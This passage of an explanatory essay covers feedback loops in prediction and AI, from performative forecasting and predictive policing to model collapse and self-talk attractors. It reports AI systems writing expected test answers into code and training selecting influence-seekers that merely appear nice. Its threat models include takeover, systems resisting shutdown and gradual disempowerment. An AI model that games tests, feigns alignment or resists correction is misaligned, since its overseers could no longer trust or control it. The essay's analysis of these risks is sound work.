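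For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to honest as we like, but the penalty for a small misreport then has to vary enormously across probabilities. To keep the distance within 0.01 when the slope is at most 0.5, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a small misreport near 2/3 about 360 times as much as the same misreport near 1/2. A model trained with this rule might be much worse at predicting probabilities where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

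*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasts that depend on what a decision maker does next. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if a regulator rescues it and an 80% chance otherwise. A forecaster can falsely claim that the bank would have a 90% chance of failing if rescued. The regulator then leaves the bank alone, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster's accurate 80% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 if the regulator had heard the truth and rescued the bank.

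The paper's remedy is zero-sum competition between two forecasters, each of which receives its own score minus the other's. If the bank becomes easier to predict, both scores rise equally and the benefit cancels. If one forecaster lies about the rescue, the other can gain by telling the truth, provided the regulator acts on the more hopeful forecast for each option. This works if the forecasters have the same beliefs, but a forecaster that knows more than its rival may again benefit from steering the regulator toward the option it can predict better.

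### Stopping the gradient

The more direct approach is to remove the gain from influence during training. Treutlein and Hudson explain how to do this with a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust a model, even though the quantity depends on the model. Applying it to f(p) removes the term g(p)f′(p) and leaves only g′(p)(f(p) − p). As long as g′(p) is positive, this is zero only when the forecast is honest, meaning f(p) = p.

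They also describe this as a game between two parts of a predictor. One part chooses a forecast p that scores as well as possible against a belief q about the event, and the other chooses q to match f(p). In an equilibrium, neither part can do better by changing its choice alone. This requires p = q and q = f(p), so every equilibrium is a fixed point. If the parts take turns making their best choice, they follow the same steps as the newspaper that keeps updating its forecast.

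In the example where a dishonest forecaster would announce 80%, a stop-gradient moves the forecast down from there, because the true chance at that point is only 72.5%, and the forecast settles at 70%. Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes has the same effect, since it treats each outcome as given. A method that tried forecasts at random and recorded the average score of each would find 80% instead. The score and the public's behaviour are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the learning method.

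A stop-gradient doesn't ensure a good fixed point. In the bank example, it leads from a forecast of 0.6 to certain failure. It also doesn't make every equilibrium an attractor, since forecasts near the equilibrium at 1/2 move away from it. Treutlein and Hudson still consider predictors with a stop-gradient safer than ones that maximize their score without it, because those with a stop-gradient report their true beliefs and don't choose among fixed points to improve their scores. In their view, the safest predictors would predict only things they can't influence.

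### How an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive

Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training methods can get around a stop-gradient. Developers often try several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep whichever gives the best results. If those results include the effects of earlier predictions, the search can select for predictors that influence outcomes, even though each training run does not.

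In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in simple simulations. In their terms, a model has an incentive to influence its future data if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the model wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a recommendation system could improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, but it won't learn to do this if its training ignores its effect on who uses the service.

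In one test, a model predicts two numbers in each round. Both have an average of zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error in that round. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round and is easy to predict. Predicting more than 0.5 therefore raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round and lowers it in the next. A model passes the test if it doesn't increase its error now to reduce it later.

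The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives the following rewards.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating therefore means giving up 0.5 now to improve later rewards. Krueger and colleagues designed the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting.

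Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers didn't change the reward or the measure of error, but learners in large populations now often failed the tests, especially when the intervals were short.

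One reason is that the outer loop selects learners over a longer period than the inner loop covers. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several rounds, the learners again cooperated, but they didn't when the outer loop covered only one round.

Population-based training could produce cooperation even with intervals of one round, apparently because a learner's past and present moves are usually the same. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one starts to defect. It earns 0.5 in the first round, so the outer loop copies it. But by the third round, both defectors face their own past defections and earn −0.5, while the cooperators earn 0. The outer loop then starts to replace the defectors, even though it only uses rewards from the most recent round.

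The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each move from experience. They set it to consider only immediate rewards and to choose a random move 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. It had mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, so it estimated about the same reward for cooperating as for defecting.

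This result depended on an artificial start, in which the learner had a false memory of a bad result from defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. But the cooperation persisted in runs extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. So behaviour that benefits a learner only in the future doesn't prove that the learner plans ahead, or even that an outer loop selected it for long-term results.

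Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so if a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner there gets the benefit. In both tests, context swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with intervals of one round, in which learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also kept Q-learning from mostly cooperating in any run.

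Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A model predicted which article each user would click on, and the service used these predictions to choose the top article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users were more likely to return if the top article interested them. With population-based training, the model became accurate faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

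Krueger and colleagues built this simulation so that users would change even without an outer loop, then tested whether an outer loop would add to the change. When they compared models of equal accuracy, the outer loop increased the change only for models that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced it for weaker ones. Context swapping didn't help, perhaps because the copies of the service had developed different audiences, so a model that suited one might not suit another.

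A video platform could create a similar outer loop unintentionally. Suppose it tries several values of the penalty δ in different countries and adopts the one that gives the lowest prediction error after a few months. In the earlier case where the variance of watch times is 500 − (f − 20)², plain retraining settles at a prediction of 20 minutes and a squared error of 500. With δ at −0.25, it settles at 40 minutes and an error of 200. The platform would therefore prefer the negative penalty to plain retraining, and visitors would watch for 30 minutes instead of 20. Each weekly fit would still use only last week's data, without looking ahead.

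### Keeping consequences out of the predictor's training

Several of these ideas appear in the Scientist AI proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that the system should learn from a static dataset, with no reward for what happens in the world. Each question should also have only one correct answer, so that the system can't influence events by choosing between equally good answers.

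The paper argues that Bayesian probability provides such an answer unless the question assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits. The proposed system would therefore reject contradictory questions.

That rule doesn't settle the bank example. The newspaper could publish a forecast of 60%, and the chance of failure would then be exactly 64.8%. But someone has to choose which forecast to assume, and forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each be correct if assumed.

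The proposal deals with this by asking a counterfactual question, much as Maxwell suggested. The system could estimate the chance of failure assuming its answer will be deleted immediately. Suppose it estimates 60%. That answer is correct for the question asked, but if the newspaper publishes it, the chance rises to 64.8%. The paper therefore suggests using another copy of the system to judge whether revealing the answer might cause harm, without changing the answer.

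The system would also keep no memory between questions, to prevent it from pursuing a goal over time. This alone wouldn't prevent the convergence that Maxwell described, because users could include the last answer in their next question. The paper acknowledges that feeding outputs and new observations back into the system could turn it into an agent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally requires training to be separate from real-world results, a condition called consequence-invariance. Training may depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's prior assumptions. Developers can't use the effects of deployed predictions to adjust the model or select future models. The rule about selection would exclude the kind of outer loop that caused learners to fail the tests in 2020.

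Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that the harm would require many coordinated errors, which makes dangerous predictors rare among all possible ones. Another is that training doesn't steer toward those rare predictors. The argument is mathematical, and they specify the design's data-processing method only as a list of requirements, so the proof doesn't show how well a working system would perform.

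The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Separate code would use these forecasts to withhold any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. For the bank, publishing 60% raises the chance of failure from 60% to 64.8%, which is an increase of about 0.2 in log-odds.

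If the threshold were 0.5 and the code checked each forecast separately, it would allow this one and the next two, which raise the log-odds by about 0.3 and 0.48. By then the chance of failure would be 80%, and only the fourth forecast would exceed the threshold. To prevent this, the code would have to compare each forecast with what would have happened if the newspaper had never published any.

Consequence-invariance likewise has to apply to a series of models. A developer could train a new predictor every year, each on a dataset that stays fixed during training. But if each dataset includes what happened after people acted on the previous year's predictions, the series is a retraining loop.

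## What have loops without goals been observed to do?

Researchers have studied feedback loops in policing, medicine, the training of language models on generated text, and conversations between copies of a language model. For policing and medicine, the evidence that a loop can go wrong comes mostly from proofs and simulations. In the language-model studies, researchers observed real models converging, though under artificial conditions.

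### Patrols that follow their own records

Some police departments use software to predict where crimes will happen and send officers there. Officers find more crimes in the places they patrol, and the software uses the records of those crimes to make its next predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this to one officer and two areas. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gets another ball of that colour.

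If the two areas have the same crime rate, each one's share of patrols settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. Like the orbits of Flint's satellite, none of these splits is an attractor.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the area with more crime. In their example the rates are 10% and 11%, so patrols in proportion to crime would give the second area 52.4%. But the proof describes the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and we ignore chance, the second area needs about 31 billion recorded crimes before it gets 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few weeks would matter far more than the difference in crime.

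The system gets closer to this limit when the crime rates differ more and it forgets old crimes. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug crime data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in 2016 to show a similar feedback effect in PredPol, a widely used commercial product. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day, while the second started with 379 balls and had an estimated 2.82. After every round, each ball had a 1% chance of being removed. Based on the daily rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulated urn moved toward giving it 100%.

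Reports from residents weaken the effect, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and crimes that officers discover get equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols in the long run. That share is off by about 3 percentage points, compared with 43 without reports. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

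They also found a simple correction. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department discards 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. The chance that a patrol goes to the first area and its record is kept is then 0.9 × 0.1, which equals the 0.1 × 0.9 chance for the second area, so the remaining records reflect crime rates rather than patrols. The correction makes the urn settle at the right split without giving it a goal.

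The correction assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true amount of crime. If people in one area rarely call the police, the loop can be stable and still wrong.

### What later work on policing found

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tried a more realistic version. They placed 40 or 400 simulated officers in Baltimore for 300 days, using the city's 2019 crime records. The more officers were in a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to detect each crime there. They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers to places with many past crimes.

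PredPol's patrols became less evenly spread over time in all eight settings that Semsar and colleagues tested. Patrols under hot spots policing also became less even in six of the eight settings when it used a month of records, and in three when it used a year. A city that went back to its old maps to avoid PredPol's feedback might therefore not escape it. PredPol was still the most accurate system on average in seven settings and spread patrols most evenly in six.

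PredPol moved patrols toward Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly toward White ones when it used records of all crimes. The racial gap also sometimes shrank, because new reports drew patrols away from the places where they had been concentrated. In a real city, the loop's rule keeps changing, so patrols may never reach the attractor that the urn model predicts.

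Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues, in which PredPol produced clear hotspots within 48 days from crimes scattered at random. Without feedback, no hotspots formed. It isn't clear how much the prediction model contributed to this, since only the ten highest-ranked regions could receive officers, and any such limit would concentrate patrols somewhere.

The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst chose 20 small target areas, and officers received a map of them without being told which had chosen them. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside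 the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but arrests per crime were no higher because more crimes happened in the areas it chose.

This is reassuring about the algorithm's immediate effect, but it is weak evidence about whether a runaway loop would develop. The algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, which police mostly learn about from the public, so patrols had little effect on the records. The two kinds of day also alternated at random within the same divisions. If patrols had slowly distorted the records, the distortion would have affected both kinds of day, and comparing them could miss it.

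The trial also points to a feedback effect that the urn leaves out. At the usual level of patrolling, crime fell by an average of 7.4% on the algorithm's days and 3.5% on the analysts' days, although the trial was too small to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent crime, an area that gets more of them will produce fewer reports, and later predictions will send officers elsewhere, which would work against the runaway effect. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several of the researchers who first reported the trial's crime figures had a financial stake in PredPol.

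A loop also needs somebody to act on the predictions. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, had generated for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. The police did not patrol any of the predicted places at the time, and fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime later reported. The software was of little use there, but because the police didn't follow these predictions, they couldn't distort the crime records.

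PredPol is now mostly out of use. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. The company was later renamed Geolitica, and its customers have since moved to SoundThinking, which the R Street Institute says includes prediction in a wider set of products.

### Medical predictions that make themselves true

In the urn model, patrols change the crime records but not the amount of crime, whereas a medical prediction can change the outcome itself. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a model predicts a high chance of death for a patient, doctors then stop life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

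van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients in this way and appear more accurate afterwards. They measure accuracy by the AUC, a standard score for how well a model tells two groups of patients apart. If we pick one patient who survived and one who died, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the survivor the better prognosis, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

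In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients but wants to spare some the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the better prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

The example has no survival rates, so suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and that the rates are as follows.

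| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the model's predictions of poor survival for one group have made that group's survival worse. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

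The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. If the hospital treats the group with the higher predicted chance of survival, and treatment never lowers anyone's chance, the AUC can't fall, however good or bad the model was initially. In a numerical experiment with many combinations of risks and treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. These results don't rely on patient data, so they show that the harm is possible but not how common it is. Doctors do use prognosis in this way, though. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients who are unlikely to benefit.

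Another check, calibration, would show that something had changed. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it did not change any patient's chances.

They consider a single deployment, but retraining makes matters worse. A model fitted to the new data would predict 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would again withhold treatment. The new model would be performatively stable, with an AUC still at 0.71. It would also be perfectly calibrated, so the miscalibration that was the only warning sign would be gone.

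The first prediction can also affect where the loop settles. Suppose the hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital treats them and 40% survive. But if an unlucky sample produces a first prediction of 28%, the hospital withholds treatment, 20% survive, and every later prediction stays below 30%. Both outcomes are stable, but half as many of these patients survive in the second.

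A helpful model can look useless for the same reason. Suppose 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment, and the two groups are the same size. If a hospital uses the model to treat the high-risk group and halves its risk, both groups have a 20% rate and the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50. If the hospital then dropped the model because of its poor score, the high-risk group's rate would return to 40%.

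A carelessly retrained model would predict 20% for everyone, so a hospital that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would stop all treatment. The high-risk group's rate would return to 40%, and the next model would lead the hospital to treat them again. The loop corrects its errors in every round but never settles. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to randomly selected care providers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other providers' patients.

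### Models trained on their own output

Language models learn from text, and a growing share of the available text comes from other language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this loop. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

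Much of this is due to limited samples. Suppose a word makes up 1% of real text, and each new model learns from 100 words that the previous one generated. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear in the first sample, in which case the next model will never use it. Over many generations, more words disappear until only one is left. A model trained on a single repeated word can only repeat it, so this is a fixed point. Which word survives is random. With unlimited text in each generation, as in Hardt's idealized model, nothing would be lost.

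The urn with equal crime rates works similarly but keeps its old balls. Each new ball changes the mixture of colours less than the one before, so the mixture settles before either colour disappears. This suggests that collapse depends on throwing old data away, and experiments support the idea.

When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, their models got only slightly worse. In the example with 100 words, ten would come from real text, and a lost word would have a 10% chance of returning in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared what happens when each generation's data replace the earlier data and when they are added to them. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about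 1.64 times the first generation's error if the data accumulate. They saw the same contrast in models that generate text, images and molecular shapes.

Hardt's results for mixtures of real and generated text are consistent with this. Collapse in the laboratory is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen to developers who keep their old data. These developers could still face a milder problem if they can't tell which new text is real, because rare words and facts would make up a shrinking share of their training data.

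### Language models talking to themselves

A loop can also form without training. When two copies of a language model talk to each other, each reply becomes part of the other's input. The state of this system is the conversation so far, and the models' fixed weights supply the rule for updating it.

In May 2025, Anthropic described such a loop in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other with little or no instruction. The conversations nearly always turned to philosophy and consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and often ended in emoji or near silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not intentionally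 trained the model to behave this way.

The basin of attraction appears to be large. Anthropic also saw the pattern within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role in those tests and some of the tasks were harmful. Still, nobody was relying on the conversations for anything, and they don't seem to have harmed anyone.

In a simpler case, described in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhilin Wang and colleagues asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The wording often ended up alternating between two versions, so that every second paraphrase was nearly the same. This limit cycle persisted when the researchers made the output more random or switched between different models and prompts.

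Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to models favouring certain phrasings and reinforcing them in each round. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander proposed similarly that the conversations arise because the model has a slight leaning toward this kind of talk, which grows when it talks to itself. Even a slight leaning could come to dominate a conversation, because if 1% of the first message is about spiritual matters and that share grows by a tenth with each reply, it reaches 17% after 30 replies and 97% after 48.

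This explains why the conversations converge, but not why they converge on bliss rather than another topic. It is also hard to rule out that the model prefers such topics in some stronger sense. As with the watch-time loop, we would learn more from an intervention than from another undisturbed run. Researchers could pair the model with a partner that keeps changing the subject. The model should follow its partner if it only has a habit, but it might look for new ways back to the topic if reaching it is a goal.

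### What the loops have in common

| Loop | Where it can settle | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols sent by past records | All patrols in one area | Counts of recorded crimes |
| Treatment based on prognosis | No treatment for patients it would help | Estimated chances of survival |
| Training on generated text | A narrow range of repetitive text | Patterns in the latest text |
| Conversation or paraphrasing | One theme, or two alternating versions | Fixed weights and the text so far |

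We can be fairly sure that nothing in the first three loops represents the end state as a goal, because the urn, the survival model and the text generator only summarize data. We are less sure about the conversations, because a large language model can represent spiritual bliss and nobody has shown what part that representation plays in them.

All four loops go wrong when they produce most of their own input, and outside information weakens the effect. In the urn, that information is a resident's phone call, and in model training it is text that people wrote. For the hospital, it would be the survival of patients who received treatment regardless of the model's prediction. But outside information helps only if it is accurate, as unreported crime shows.

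The loops differ most in how easily someone could notice the problem. A reader can see at once that a list of jackrabbits doesn't belong in an article about churches. But the police department has no record of the crimes its officers missed, and the hospital's records would show that the model had become more accurate.

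## When does a loop without a goal become a safety concern?

A hospital's prediction loop can shorten patients' lives without having a goal. Floods can also kill people without having a goal, so the harm alone doesn't show whether such loops belong to the study of AI safety or only to medicine and policing. Kosoy thinks a field built around convergence would cover far too much, while Flint thinks a field built around agents would leave out systems that matter.

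### Where AI risk begins and ends

Kosoy argues that if converging on a bad state were enough to make something an "optimization risk", the category would have to include pandemics, because bacteria spread so reliably, and runaway global warming, because it keeps driving temperatures up. It would even include the speculative danger that a particle accelerator could make the vacuum collapse, since the resulting bubble would keep expanding. These hazards need very different remedies, so a category that includes all of them gives little guidance on what to do.

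Kosoy thinks learning sets AI apart. An engineer designing a flood barrier can study how water behaves and rely on it to behave the same way next year, but an engineer designing a barrier against a learning agent has to expect the agent to study the barrier. Kosoy accepts that many dangerous systems will be ones nobody designed as agents, but only because agency can arise in them anyway.

*The ground of optimization* focuses on optimizing systems, a category broader than goal-directed agents but narrower than all AI systems, which include networks that only identify faces. The AI researcher Eric Drexler had discussed the other two groups. Flint thinks optimizing systems deserve special attention because they can reshape the world. Once people push the world into a basin of attraction, it will move toward the target without further help. He also treats life on Earth as an optimizing system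 with its own basin, and defines an existential catastrophe as the moment when life leaves it. A process could push life out of that basin even if the process had no goal.

A commenter on Flint's essay used his definition to argue for AI risk without mentioning search or stored objectives. The commenter predicted that companies will apply increasingly general AI systems to valuable tasks, and that these systems will withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to turn them off. Some could then reliably bring about a result that nobody wanted. The commenter also saw a drawback in the definition, which can't express what a system is trying to do. Dovetail's *Optimization* also distinguishes systems that are trying to do something. It argues that only some optimization is dangerous, and that agents seem especially so because, unlike a ball in a valley, they are trying to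 change things.

Kosoy is right that remedies matter. A police department can correct its crime records by discarding some of them, but this would not stop an agent that wanted every patrol in one area. This difference is a reason to study loops and agents separately, but not to ignore the loops. A process can also get round a barrier without learning. Populations of bacteria become resistant to antibiotics even though no individual bacterium learns anything. So it is more useful to ask how easily a process gets round attempts to stop it than whether it learns in Kosoy's sense.

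### Getting what we measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how society could lose control without any one AI system suddenly seizing it. He begins by arguing that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police can lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints, which may be easier than preventing crime.

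Machine learning widens this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. At first, people notice the problems and choose better measures. But as the system becomes more complex, fixing the problems also takes trial and error, which needs its own measure. Christiano expects that millions of systems, each pursuing some simple goal, would eventually hinder large-scale repairs. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

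Christiano's second danger is that training may produce systems that seek influence. Such systems would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. If developers then gave more power to systems that seemed nice, they would be rewarding the appearance of niceness. A war or cyberattack could later make many automated systems fail at once, with no way to recover. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers.

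According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code. This is good evidence of a gap between what developers measure and what they want, but weaker evidence of influence-seeking, since a system can cheat on a test without seeking anything beyond a passing score.

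The researcher Carl Shulman objected that essays like Christiano's can mislead readers into thinking that no AI system takes control by force. He argued that any effective army would by that stage consist of machines, so badly aligned systems would have military power that people could not overcome. If he is right, a slow decline that no one directs could still end in a takeover by systems with goals. Christiano also presents both dangers as results of failing to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want, so his essay doesn't show that the same decline would occur if people succeeded.

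The watch-time loop only partly fits his account. It responds to a measurement, but it doesn't search for ways to increase watch time, and it stops at 20 minutes even though higher predictions would keep visitors watching longer.

### Competition that no company directs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts less weight on the goals of individual systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to play out the same way regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who leads. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to divert that friend alone.

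Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says "agent-agnostic" refers to what best explains the result. In a market, for example, the roles of producer and consumer, monopolies or unions, and regulations may explain the result better than any particular firm's choices.

Critch's main story, the "Production Web", begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that use it to automate management outcompete those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can run without people. For a long time, they sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Industry gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

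In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the stricter ones must follow or decline. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. This pressure works as a control loop by removing slower ways of producing things, whoever uses them. He therefore recommends reducing the pressure as well as giving AI systems better preferences. He also stresses that some of these processes are good, and supports a proposal for companies to compete at providing AI regulation.

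Kosoy replied that the story seemed to be about ordinary misalignment, in which each company's software fails to serve its owners. If it did serve them, the owners could ask it to find better ways to cooperate. Christiano similarly argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds would stop going to shareholders. He added that preserving human values should reduce efficiency very little. He thought competition would do harm mainly through war or insecure property rights.

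Critch gave the example of a company board that meets regularly with an automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels them to keep up with its rivals. Even if the system warns that it will now serve the board less well, the board tells it to carry on. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none will do so alone. Obedient systems could plausibly produce a result their owners dislike in this way, but only if the boards fail to agree to slow down together.

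How quickly they would need to agree depends on how strong the pressure is. Suppose companies with human review have 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year. If companies without review grow by 5.1%, they will need about 2,300 years to reach half the market. At 7% they will need about 116 years, and at 15% about 24. The market approaches the same attractor in each case, but in the slowest one the rules would almost certainly change first. Critch accepts that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he thinks ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. His stories don't establish how large, and one commenter asked for a detailed study of a single such process, with evidence that it exists.

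### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from companies to culture and the state. According to the paper, people keep institutions serving their interests both explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people to do the work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income, so a company or government that neglects people's needs usually loses money, staff or support.

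In dynamical terms, this dependence is a restoring force. When an institution drifts away from what people want, its need for workers and taxpayers pulls it back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this pull by replacing the workers. They compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Automating the police and military would also remove the chance that human officers and soldiers refuse an order.

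Other institutions might not make up for the loss. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people without jobs, it would ease their poverty but make them dependent on the state. The companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Automation can also speed up when people expect it, since they have less reason to train for a job that may soon disappear. This could all happen even if every AI system did what its user asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

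*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response from August 2025, argues that the economic step is unconvincing. People who lose their wages could still own capital, and if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Wealth would be concentrated among a few owners, but not everyone would be disempowered. The heads of a few governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. The essay offers a guess that aligned AI leaving every human powerless is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

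The essay is a set of rough notes and its figure of ten is a guess, but its argument about owners is strong. The argument is much less reassuring for everyone else, because a citizen who has lost all influence over the economy and the state gains little if a few hundred other people keep theirs. The essay acknowledges that market forces could cause this without anyone setting out to seize power.

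It also argues that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive. The expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause a sudden social break, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

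This criticism is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and revolutions and argue that AI would make each less effective. The disagreement is over whether resistance would grow faster than the means of resisting would shrink. Extra time helps only while the people who want to change course still have some way to do it.

### Five questions to ask about any process

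These arguments suggest five questions that people can answer without deciding what counts as an optimizer:

- How large is the process's effect on the world?
- How bad is the state it moves toward?
- How wide is the basin, meaning from how many starting points does it get there?
- Does it get round new obstacles?
- Can people still stop or retarget it?

A wide basin of attraction makes a bad state harder to avoid, but the process can still be stopped. The watch-time loop undoes any change to its prediction, but a single change to its rule, such as no longer using predictions to rank videos, is enough to move it permanently.

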